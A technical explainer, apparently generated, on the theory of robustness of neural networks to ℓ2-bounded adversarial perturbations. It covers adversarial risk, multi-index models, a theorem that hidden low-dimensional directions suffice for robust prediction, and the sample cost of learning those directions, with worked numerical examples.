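# Do learned low-dimensional features make neural networks robust to ℓ2-bounded perturbations?

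## What are ℓ2-bounded attacks and learned features?

A neural network is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and d is often in the thousands. Training sets the weights so that the predictions match known answers on a set of examples. A network that does well on ordinary inputs can still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, and they call the study of how to withstand such inputs adversarial robustness.

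Part of that study concerns features, the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input to make a prediction. In many problems, a few features contain all the information needed for the answer, and a network can learn them from data. Whether such features also protect the network against small, deliberate changes to its input is partly a mathematical question, so "small change", "protect" and "feature" need exact definitions.

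### The attack and the adversarial risk

A network takes an input vector x, whose correct label is y, and makes a prediction f(x). An attacker adds a vector δ to the input, which changes it to x + δ. In an ℓ2-bounded attack, the Euclidean length ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) may not exceed a fixed number ε, called the attack budget. Within that limit, the attacker can put the whole change into one coordinate or spread it across all of them. Much of the experimental literature instead uses an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change in each coordinate separately. The two measures can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, a change of 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates has size 0.1 under ℓ∞ but Euclidean length 10.

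To score a predictor under attack, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, use the adversarial risk:

AR(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(x + δ) − y)² ]

For each pair of input and label, the attacker picks the change within the budget that makes the squared error largest, and the expectation E averages that error over all pairs. When ε = 0, this is the standard risk, the ordinary mean squared error. The adversarial risk is never smaller than the standard risk, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. AR\* is the lowest adversarial risk that any predictor in a given class can reach, and it is usually well above zero. The tolerance η is how far a learned predictor's adversarial risk may exceed AR\*.

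The formula assumes that the attacker knows the true label, including its random noise. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) prefers a definition in which the attacker does not know that label. If absolute error replaces squared error, the attacker's knowledge of the label raises the risk by at most the average size of the noise.

### The worst attack on a linear predictor

For a linear predictor, f(x) = w·x, the maximum has a closed form. Adding δ changes the output from w·x to w·x + w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, hence at most ε‖w‖, and it reaches that value when δ points along w, that is, when δ = ±εw/‖w‖. The attacker can therefore shift the output by any amount between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖ and by nothing more, a fact that Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives in one line. Under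 squared error the best choice is an endpoint, with the sign that pushes the prediction further from y. The error grows by ε‖w‖, and the loss becomes

(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖)².

If w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = 6, the prediction is 7 and the squared error is 1. The length of w is 5, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can move the output by up to 2.5. The attacker does this with δ = (0.3, 0.4), which raises the prediction to 9.5 and the squared error to 3.5² = 12.25. A change of the same length at right angles to w, such as (0.4, −0.3), leaves the prediction at 7. When the dimension d is large, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to w, so a random change of length ε typically moves the output by only about ε‖w‖/√d, which makes random noise a poor substitute for an attack.

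*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the formula for attacks bounded in any norm, with the dual norm replacing ‖w‖. The dual norm is the Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends the formula to attackers who may perturb some training examples more than others, within an overall limit. Every version penalizes large weights, much as ridge regression does by adding a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss. Above a certain attack size, which the 2023 paper computes from the training data, the best weights are all zero, so the predictor's output doesn't depend on its input.

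Short of that extreme, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculated this tradeoff exactly for inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians and whose label is θ₀·x plus noise. The weights that minimize adversarial risk point in the same direction as θ₀ but are shorter. Suppose θ₀ has length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.5. Up to a scaling by dimension, their formulas then give the true weights a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of about 2.05. Shrinking the weights to 52% of their length lowers the adversarial risk to its minimum, about 1.76, but raises the standard risk to 1.23.

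### Two-layer networks and hidden directions

The simplest network that can learn features has two layers:

f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx + b)

W is a matrix of weights with N rows, one for each neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of its row w_j with the input x, adds a bias b_j and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The rows of W therefore determine which directions of the input the network responds to. The last layer, the readout, adds up the N results with weights a.

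An attack δ on such a network shifts each w_j·x by w_j·δ. If all the rows point along one direction, only the part of δ along that direction has any effect. The attacker has more options when the rows point along a hundred different directions, because moving x along any of them changes at least one w_j·x.

Which directions ought the rows to have? That depends on the data, and the theory uses a model from statistics in which the question has a definite answer. In a multi-index model the expected label depends on the input only through k fixed directions u₁, …, u_k, with k much smaller than d:

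E[y | x] = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x) = g(Ux)

The u's are the hidden directions. They have length 1, are orthogonal to one another, and are the rows of the matrix U. The link function g can be any function of k numbers. When k = 1, the model is a single-index model.

Suppose d = 100, k = 1, every entry of u is 0.1, and the label is tanh(u·x) plus noise, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. Each of the 100 coordinates has a small influence on the label, but only through u·x, which is a tenth of their sum. With k = 2, the expected label might be the product of u₁·x and u₂·x, which depends on both numbers.

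When k is larger than 1, data cannot identify the individual hidden directions, because rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane and adjusting g to match gives the same labels. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, therefore define the goal as estimating the subspace that the directions span. Feature recovery means learning rows of W that lie in that subspace, which reduces the problem from d dimensions to k.

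The model is a simplification, since its features are linear functions of the input, whereas a deep network computes nonlinear ones. Bruna and Hsu present it as a special case of nonlinear feature learning. The model has a known right answer, so one can check what a network has learned against it.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training lowers the average loss on unchanged inputs, usually by gradient descent. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of examples.

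Adversarial training applies the same procedure to attacked inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulated it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change δ that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed. The outer problem is to find the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. In practice, each training step attacks a batch using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked batch.

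The inner level needs no search for a linear predictor because the solution has a closed form. Networks generally do need one, and the standard method is a projected gradient attack. The attack starts at or near the original input, computes how the loss responds to each input coordinate, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the total change is now longer than ε, the attack shrinks it back to length ε (the projection) before taking the next step. In their main experiments, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use five steps in training and twenty in testing, with ε = 1 and d = 100.

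This kind of search can miss the worst change, so it can underestimate the adversarial risk and make a network look robust when the attack was only weak. Mądry and colleagues tested for this problem by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The search reached nearly the same loss every time, with no outliers, so a much stronger attack of the same gradient-based type is unlikely, though not ruled out. Their adversarially trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest ℓ∞ attacks they tried. Adversarial training has lasted better than most defences, and Sabelli still counts it among the most effective in 2026.

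### Why the attack budget stays constant as the dimension grows

If each coordinate of x has variance 1, the length of x is about √d, which is 10 when d = 100 and 100 when d = 10,000. A bound of ε = 1 is 10% of the input's length in the first case and 1% in the second. Letting ε grow like √d would keep this percentage constant, which might seem fairer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues argue against scaling the budget with the input's length. Suppose the label depends on u·x for a single hidden direction u. An attacker who chooses δ = εu moves that feature by ε, whatever d is. The feature's typical size does not grow with d either. In the Gaussian case its standard deviation is 1 in any dimension, so a budget of 1 moves it by a full standard deviation. At d = 10,000, a budget of 10% of the input's length would move it by ten standard deviations, enough to give almost any input the feature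 value of almost any other. No predictor could do much against that. Robust prediction is neither trivial nor hopeless when ε stays constant as d grows.

Networks with random weights are vulnerable at the same scale. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that changing the input to an untrained convolutional network by a length of about ‖x‖/√d is typically enough to flip the sign of the output, and that a single gradient step finds such a change. This length is a constant when the input's coordinates are of ordinary size, so a constant ℓ2 budget can threaten a network that hasn't learned its features. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it doesn't cover trained networks.

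### Early results on robustness and its costs

The study of adversarial examples in deep networks began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who searched in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that makes a network misclassify an image. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (a Euclidean length of roughly 1.7) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class,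 where a single training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. In this setting, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks of constant size takes about √d times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm, where d is the number of input dimensions. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict in a simple setting, and argued that robust classifiers learn different features from standard ones.

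Low dimension alone does not remove the √d gap, which appears even though the two Gaussian clouds have a single hidden direction, the line through their centres. However, the attacker in that example works under an ℓ∞ limit, and an ℓ∞ change of constant size can have a Euclidean length that grows like √d. Schmidt and colleagues left the ℓ2 case to later work.

We can also expect the right features to matter more under attack than without one. Suppose the label is the first of 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, with no noise, and a linear predictor puts the correct weight of 1 on that coordinate and a stray weight of 0.01 on each of the other 99. The stray weights raise the standard risk only from 0 to about 0.01, but with ε = 1 they raise the adversarial risk from 1 to about 1.18. A predictor that uses only the hidden direction avoids this increase. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove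 that, under a condition on how the input's directions relate to one another, restricting a predictor to the hidden directions never increases the adversarial risk. However, a network has to learn those directions from data, and standard training does not account for attacks. Can features learned this way make a network robust to ℓ2-bounded changes without requiring an amount of extra data that grows with d?

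## Which low-dimensional projection is best for robust prediction?

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the data, a predictor gains no robustness to ℓ2 attacks by using directions outside the hidden subspace. For ordinary prediction, the hidden directions are enough because the expected label depends only on them. This alone does not settle the robust case, because a predictor that spread its weight over many coordinates, including some outside the subspace, could have been safer if no small perturbation could then do much harm.

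### The assumption and the theorem

Each input x can be split into x∥ = Ux, which contains the k hidden coordinates, and x⊥, which contains the other d − k coordinates, measured along any orthonormal directions that complete the hidden ones to a full basis. The independence assumption is that the pair (x∥, y) is independent of x⊥, so knowing x⊥ gives no information about the hidden coordinates, the label, or how the two are related. It holds, for example, when the input is a standard Gaussian vector and the label is g(Ux) plus independent noise. It fails when the hidden coordinates are correlated with the rest of the input, and the best directions can then differ from the hidden ones.

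Now take any predictor f, however complicated, and average its predictions over all inputs that share the same hidden coordinates z:

h(z) = E[f(x) | Ux = z]

Theorem 1 of the paper is that the averaged predictor is at least as robust as the original:

AR(h(Ux)) ≤ AR(f)

If f has the lowest adversarial risk in some class, AR\*, then some function of the k hidden coordinates has adversarial risk at most AR\*. The theorem assumes that such an f exists. The averaged predictor may fall outside the class. Averaging a polynomial gives a polynomial of the same degree or lower, but averaging a ReLU network over Gaussian coordinates generally gives a smooth function, which a finite ReLU network can only approximate. With that qualification, robust learning splits into finding U and then approximating a function of k variables instead of d.

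### The proof

We can write the predictor as f(x∥, x⊥) and split the attack the same way, into δ∥ and δ⊥. We then lower the adversarial risk of f in stages until it reaches that of h.

First, forbid the attacker to touch the remaining coordinates, so that δ⊥ = 0. Taking options away from an attacker cannot raise the risk, hence

AR(f) ≥ E[ max over ‖δ∥‖ ≤ ε of (f(x∥ + δ∥, x⊥) − y)² ].

Next, fix x∥ and y and average over x⊥. The attacker in the line above sees x⊥ before choosing δ∥. An attacker who has to choose without seeing it does at most as much damage, since the average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of the average. With E⊥ for the average over x⊥, the expected loss at this x∥ and y is therefore at least

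max over ‖δ∥‖ ≤ ε of E⊥[(f(x∥ + δ∥, x⊥) − y)²].

Then expand the square. For a fixed δ∥, let m be the average of f(x∥ + δ∥, x⊥) over x⊥. The mean squared distance from y is the squared distance of the average from y, plus a variance:

E⊥[(f(x∥ + δ∥, x⊥) − y)²] = (m − y)² + Var⊥(f) ≥ (m − y)².

The number m is an average over x⊥ given the true hidden coordinates x∥ and the label y, while h(x∥ + δ∥) is an average over x⊥ among inputs whose hidden coordinates are x∥ + δ∥. The two are equal if the distribution of x⊥ depends on neither the label nor the hidden coordinates. Both conditions hold under the independence assumption, so m = h(x∥ + δ∥).

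Averaging over x∥ and y now gives

AR(f) ≥ E[ max over ‖δ∥‖ ≤ ε of (h(x∥ + δ∥) − y)² ],

and the right-hand side is exactly the adversarial risk of h(Ux). That predictor ignores δ⊥, so its attacker does best to spend the whole budget on δ∥.

In the earlier example, the label equals the first of 100 coordinates, and the linear predictor has stray weights of 0.01 on the other 99. Its adversarial risk at ε = 1 is 1.179. Confining the attacker to the first coordinate lowers this to 1.169. Hiding the other 99 coordinates from the attacker then lowers it to 1.010, and dropping the variance leaves 1, the adversarial risk of h(z) = z. Hiding the coordinates therefore accounts for 0.159 of the 0.179 total reduction. An attacker who can see them knows which way the stray terms have moved the prediction and can push it further in that direction. If the remaining coordinates are independent of the first,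 they are no more useful to the predictor than random numbers, so hiding them removes this advantage without discarding useful information.

### Losses other than squared error

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues state the theorem for squared error. The extension to other losses is derived here, and it takes one line, because squared error matters only in the stage that expands the square. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For any loss ℓ that is convex in the prediction, it gives

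E⊥[ℓ(f(x∥ + δ∥, x⊥), y)] ≥ ℓ(h(x∥ + δ∥), y),

and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. The hidden directions are therefore also sufficient for absolute error, and for the logistic and hinge losses common in classification.

The number of classification mistakes is not a convex loss, so the averaging argument does not apply to it. A different argument works for any loss. As before, we restrict the attacker to the hidden coordinates. Because x⊥ is independent of everything else in the problem, the risk of f under this restricted attack is the average, over values v of x⊥, of the adversarial risk of the predictor f(Ux, v). At least one v gives an adversarial risk no higher than this average. Fixing x⊥ at that v for every input gives a predictor that depends only on Ux and whose adversarial risk is no higher than that of f.

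### How an attack changes the readout

The theorem fixes the directions but leaves open what to do with them, and the best function of the hidden coordinates under attack is usually different from the link function g. The simplest example has one hidden direction, a standard Gaussian input and no noise, so that y = u·x. Consider predictors of the form c·u·x with c between 0 and 1. Without an attack the error has size (1 − c)|u·x|, and the worst attack adds εc, the budget times the length of the weights. The mean square of u·x is 1 and its mean absolute value is √(2/π), about 0.80. Squaring the worst error and averaging gives

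AR = (1 − c)² + 2√(2/π)·ε·c(1 − c) + ε²c².

Minimizing over c gives c = 1 for small budgets, c = 0 for large ones, and in between

c = (1 − √(2/π)·ε) / (1 − 2√(2/π)·ε + ε²).

| Attack budget ε | Best c | AR at best c | AR at c = 1 | Standard risk at best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
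| 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

The two thresholds are at ε ≈ 0.80 and ε ≈ 1.25. Lowering c slightly from 1 reduces the error an attacker can cause in proportion to ε, but adds ordinary error in proportion to |u·x|, which averages 0.80. This helps only if ε is above 0.80. A similar comparison at c = 0 gives 1/0.80 = 1.25 as the threshold above which even slight use of the feature does more harm than good.

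Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, proved that no direction does better than u for linear predictors. They minimized the adversarial risk over all weight vectors and found that, for inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance, the solution is a rescaled copy of the true weights, with the same two thresholds. They used this result to build a two-stage estimator, which first estimates the true weights by standard statistical methods and then adjusts them for the attack. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, pointed out that plain gradient descent passes through the same solution. Started from zero on such inputs, with unlimited data, it moves in a straight line towards the true weights, so it visits every c between 0 and 1, and for ε = 1 the best place to stop is halfway.

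Nonlinear readouts can do better than linear ones. Theorem 1 allows any function of u·x, and beyond ε = 1.25, where the best linear predictor ignores its input, a nonlinear predictor can still use the feature. One such predictor outputs 0 when |u·x| is at most ε, and otherwise moves u·x towards zero by ε. Its worst error is the smaller of |u·x| and 2ε, while a constant prediction of 0 has error |u·x|. At ε = 1.25, this lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to about 0.98, a small gain that comes from the readout alone.

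Label noise removes the first threshold. In Javanmard and colleagues' formula for noisy labels, the best weights are shorter than the true ones for every positive budget, which is why the best weights in the earlier example with ε = 0.5 were shrunk to 52%. At c = 1, a noisy label already differs from the prediction, and the attacker increases that difference. Reducing c slightly lowers the attacker's contribution immediately, while the ordinary error it adds is at first negligible next to the noise.

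This dependence on noise also explains why the independence assumption covers the label's whole distribution, whereas the multi-index model restricts only its mean. Let v be a direction outside the hidden subspace, and suppose the noise is large when v·x is negative and absent when it is positive. Suppose also that v·x varies so widely that an attack of length ε almost never changes its sign. The expected label still depends only on u·x. But with ε = 0.5, a predictor does better if it shrinks u·x only for the noisy inputs, and identifying those inputs requires v·x.

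### Why the attack has to be Euclidean

The last stage of the proof relied on the fact that projecting an attack δ onto the hidden subspace never increases its Euclidean length, since ‖δ‖² = ‖δ∥‖² + ‖δ⊥‖² by Pythagoras. An attacker can therefore replace any attack on a predictor h(Ux) with one that lies entirely in the hidden subspace, has the same effect, and stays within the budget.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε per coordinate, this is no longer true. Suppose the input has 37 coordinates, and u has a first entry of 0.8 and 36 further entries of 0.1, which gives it length 1. An attacker who adds ε to every coordinate moves u·x by 0.8ε + 3.6ε = 4.4ε. The projection of this attack onto u has a first coordinate of 3.52ε, which exceeds the limit. An attacker confined to changes along u can move u·x by only 1.25ε before the first coordinate reaches the limit. The proof compares f under the confined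 attack with h under the full one. In ℓ2 the two attacks have the same effect on u·x, but in this example the full attack moves u·x about 3.5 times as far as the confined one.

The theorem itself also fails, as Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues illustrate with linear predictors. Their example needs some repair. They take labels without noise and a small budget, and state that the best weights then leave the direction of u. In fact, with noiseless labels the best weights stay exactly at u until ε exceeds 0.80/√m, where m is the number of nonzero entries of u. The reason is the same as for the threshold at 0.80 in the ℓ2 case. With label noise of variance σ² the counterexample works for every positive budget, however small. The risk formula comes from Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, a second paper with the same main title by the same two researchers:

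AR∞(w) = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁², with s² = ‖w − u‖² + σ²

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The function is convex, so its minimum is where the derivatives vanish. Solving for each weight gives

wᵢ = uᵢ − τ·sign(uᵢ),

with the same τ for every coordinate, and wᵢ = 0 wherever |uᵢ| is below τ. When ε is small, τ is about 0.80·σ·ε. An ℓ2 attack calls for multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which preserves their direction. An ℓ∞ attack calls for subtracting the same amount from each, which changes the direction unless all the nonzero entries of u have the same size. Dohmatob and Scetbon found the same pattern, known in statistics as soft thresholding, when they minimized a simpler expression that stays within a constant factor of the true risk.

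In the example with 37 coordinates, let σ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The best linear predictor puts a weight of about 0.705 on the first coordinate and 0.005 on each of the others, and its adversarial risk is about 1.50. The true weights have a risk of 1.90, and the best multiple of u has a risk of 1.68. Averaging the best predictor over the remaining directions, as in Theorem 1, gives a multiple of u and so raises the risk to at least 1.68.

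The gap can become much wider in high dimensions. Dohmatob and Scetbon analyse true weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/d, with almost no label noise and an ℓ∞ budget of about 1/log d. The weights add up to roughly log d, so an attacker can change the true predictor's output by about 1 however large d is. Yet the adversarial risk of the best linear predictor tends to zero as d grows, because it can keep the few large weights and drop the many small ones. The small weights add little accuracy but account for most of the change an attacker can cause. For a million coordinates and no noise, their formula gives the true weights a risk of 1.09, which rescaling cannot bring below 1.08, while the first 20 weights alone have a risk of 0.21.

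For ℓ∞ attacks, knowing the hidden directions exactly is not enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues list the best low-dimensional projection under such attacks as an open question.

### Hidden directions need not be robust

Theorem 1 compares predictors with one another but gives no upper bound on AR\*. In the noiseless example with ε = 1.5, a linear predictor given the exact u can do no better than output 0, and its adversarial risk equals the variance of the label. Even then, no other projection is better than the hidden direction.

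A common account of adversarial examples, associated with Tsipras and colleagues among others, divides predictive features into robust ones, which stay predictive under attack, and non-robust ones, which do not. On this account, standard training makes networks vulnerable because it relies on non-robust features. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues don't use this division. Their k hidden features may be of either kind, and learning the hidden directions only discards the other d − k dimensions. The readout then selects among the k features, and robust training should make it rely on the robust ones, if there are any.

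Suppose two hidden features, a and b, have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and are independent of each other and of the rest of the input. The label is 0.1a + 10b, so each feature accounts for half of its variance of 2. An attack of length 1 can move a by only 0.1 standard deviations, but it can move b by ten. The exact formula 0.1a + 10b has a standard risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of about 100. The readout 0.1a, which ignores b, has a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of about 1.17. Both readouts use only the hidden directions. A network that recovered those directions perfectly and then fitted its last layer to unperturbed inputs would learn the exact formula.

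## How does standard training find the hidden directions, and at what cost?

The two-stage defence first recovers the hidden directions by standard training, then trains the readout against attacks. The first stage involves no attacks, so it can use methods from ordinary learning theory. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues specify which first-layer weights are good enough and prove their robustness guarantee for any such weights, so any training procedure that produces them will work. They take their training procedures from earlier work.

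### What the first layer has to deliver

The neurons' weights have to lie in the hidden subspace and also point in enough different directions within it. Suppose k = 2 and the label is z₁z₂, where z₁ = u₁·x and z₂ = u₂·x. If every neuron points along u₁ or u₂, the readout can only add a function of z₁ to a function of z₂, and no such sum equals the product. Neurons along u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ can represent the product, because z₁z₂ = ((z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²)/4.

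An α-deterministic feature learner (DFL) is a procedure that achieves this coverage to any chosen accuracy ζ, given enough samples. It returns N weight vectors of length 1 such that, for every unit vector u in the hidden subspace,

(number of neurons with wᵢ·u ≥ 1 − ζ) / N ≥ α·ζ^((k−1)/2).

The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so ζ = 0.01 allows an angle of about 8 degrees. The power of ζ is needed because a narrower cone contains fewer neurons. With k = 2 and neurons spread evenly around the circle, 4.5% of them lie within 8 degrees of any direction. Since √0.01 = 0.1, that corresponds to α = 0.45, about the best possible value. A smaller α means more of the neurons are wasted or bunched together. With k = 1 the exponent is zero, and a share α of the neurons must point along u and another share α along −u.

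An (α, β)-stochastic feature learner (SFL) returns random weights. At least αN of the neurons must lie almost inside the hidden subspace, which means that the part of each one outside it is short:

‖wᵢ − UᵀUwᵢ‖² ≤ ζ.

Within the subspace, the directions of these neurons must be drawn independently from a distribution whose density is everywhere at least β times the uniform density. β = 1 requires a uniform distribution, and smaller values allow a less even spread. An SFL with enough neurons, about 1/(αβζ^((k−1)/2)) up to logarithmic factors, is also a DFL.

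Untrained weights fall far short of both standards. In 100 dimensions, a random unit vector w has about a 1 in 10³⁷ chance of satisfying w·u ≥ 0.9. The overlap w·u typically starts at about 1/√d, and training has to raise it to nearly 1.

### How the link function sets the cost

How hard this is depends on the link function g. For Gaussian inputs, the natural way to describe g is through the Hermite polynomials, which begin

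He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, He₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

For a standard Gaussian z, the average of Heᵢ(z)Heⱼ(z) is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Any g with finite variance is a sum c₀ + c₁He₁(z) + c₂He₂(z) + …, with coefficients cⱼ = E[g(z)Heⱼ(z)]. The information exponent s is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for He₂ and 3 for He₃.

If a neuron has overlap m with u, the correlation between Heⱼ(w·x) and Heⱼ(u·x) is mʲ, and the gradient's component along u is of order m^(s−1). At d = 10,000 the initial overlap is about 0.01, so this component is of order 1 for tanh, 0.01 for He₂ and 0.0001 for He₃, and it has to stand out from sampling noise. Bruna and Hsu report that training that uses each sample once needs about d samples when s = 1, d log d when s = 2, and d^(s−1) for larger s. Smoothing the loss reduces the number of samples to d^(s/2). Efficient methods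 cannot improve on this if they use the labels only through correlations (averages of y multiplied by some function of x).

Other methods can do better by transforming the label first. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent s\* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation T(y) of the label can produce.

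Suppose y = He₃(z), where z = u·x. The averages of y·z and y·He₂(z) are both zero, so the exponent s is 3. Squaring the label lowers the exponent to 2, because E[y²·He₂(z)] = 6/√2 ≈ 4.2, and cubing it lowers the exponent to 1, because E[y³·z] ≈ 22. Transforming the label helps because every label above 0.82 comes from an input with z > 2, so the average of just those inputs points along u.

For y = He₂(u·x), no transformation T of the label lowers the exponent to 1. The label is the same at z = u·x and −z, so T(y)·z averages to zero for every T, and s = s\* = 2. A large label still shows that z is far from zero, but not whether it is positive or negative. Damian and colleagues show that s\* is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for the rest. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues mistakenly state that it is 1 for all polynomials, but this doesn't change the sample counts, because d samples suffice in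 both cases, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

| Link function | s | s\* | Each sample used once | Best using correlations | Best with transformed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| He₂(z) | 2 | 2 | d log d | d | d |
| He₃(z) | 3 | 1 | d² | d^1.5 | d |
| He₄(z) | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

The last column is the larger of d and d^(s\*/2). Damian and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this sample count and prove matching lower bounds for two broad classes of efficient algorithms. One of the bounds assumes a standard conjecture. Exhaustive search over all directions would need only about d samples, even for z²e^(−z²), but it takes far too long to run.

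Transforming the labels can also reveal directions that affect only the noise. If y = (u·x)·ξ, where ξ is independent noise with mean zero, the expected label is 0 for every input, so no correlation method can find u. Squaring the label makes E[y² | x] proportional to (u·x)², which is easy to learn from. A robust predictor sometimes needs such directions because the best amount of shrinkage depends on how noisy the label is.

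### One hidden direction: two steps on each sample

Neural networks can transform labels without being programmed to do so. The first procedure that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use comes from *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024). It takes two gradient steps on each sample before drawing a fresh one.

If we ignore constants and the network's own small output, the first step adds γ·y·σ′(w·x)·x to a neuron's weights, where γ is the step size. This moves w·x by γ·y·σ′(w·x)·‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of a small constant divided by d moves w·x by a small constant times y. The second step is proportional to y·σ′(w·x)·x at the new w·x, which contains y. Expanding σ′ as a power series therefore gives terms in y², y³ and so on. For He₃, the y³ term moves the weights towards u, which a single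 step does not do.

After each pair of steps, the procedure moves the neuron most of the way back to where it was and rescales it to length 1. Without the move back, the rescaling could reduce the overlap by more than the two steps increase it. Lee and colleagues prove that for every polynomial link some power of the label has information exponent 1, or 2 if the polynomial is even, and that the power required does not grow with d. About d samples, up to logarithmic factors, raise the overlap from 1/√d to a nearly constant level, and about d/ζ² more samples raise it to 1 − ζ. The result is an SFL with β = 1 and an α that shrinks at most logarithmically with d.

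The proof gives each neuron its own random polynomial activation, since only some activations pick out the right power of y. For ReLU networks, the best gradient-training guarantee that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite still needs about dˢ samples. In practice, ReLU networks also seem to benefit from reusing samples. When Lee and colleagues trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on He₃, repeated steps on one fixed dataset reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. Training that used each sample once did not find the direction even with about d² samples.

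### Several hidden directions: one large step

For multi-index polynomials, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues adapt a 2022 procedure by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi. It sets the readout weights so that the network's initial output is zero, then takes one large gradient step with weight decay that exactly cancels the starting weights. Each neuron's new weights are therefore its gradient, rescaled to length 1.

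For a ReLU neuron, that gradient is proportional to the average of y·x over the inputs with w·x ≥ 0. With Gaussian inputs the average is approximately

½·E[yx] + (E[y]·w + UᵀHUw)/√(2π),

where H is the average Hessian, the k × k matrix of the average second derivatives of g. Only the last term sends different neurons to different places in the hidden subspace, and it is small, because a random w has a component of length only about 1/√d there. The first term would point all the neurons the same way, and the second would leave them where they started. The procedure therefore begins by subtracting from the labels their mean and their best linear fit, which removes both terms.

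After the subtraction, the step maps each random starting vector w to UᵀHUw, so the directions it finds depend on H. For the label z₁z₂, H swaps the two coordinates, so neurons that started evenly spread stay evenly spread. For He₂(z₁) + 0.01·He₂(z₂), H shrinks the second coordinate a hundredfold relative to the first, so most neurons end up close to u₁ or −u₁, and β falls to 0.01. For He₂(z₁) + He₃(z₂), the step doesn't find u₂, because the second derivative of He₃ averages to zero. For z₁ + He₂(z₂), it doesn't find u₁, because the subtraction removed the only term that depends on u₁.

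H must therefore have full rank, and the ratio κ of its largest to its smallest singular value must not be too large. (The published condition is a lower bound on κ, but the argument works only with an upper bound.) About d² + d/ζ² samples are then enough, with α = 1 and a β that depends on κ and k.

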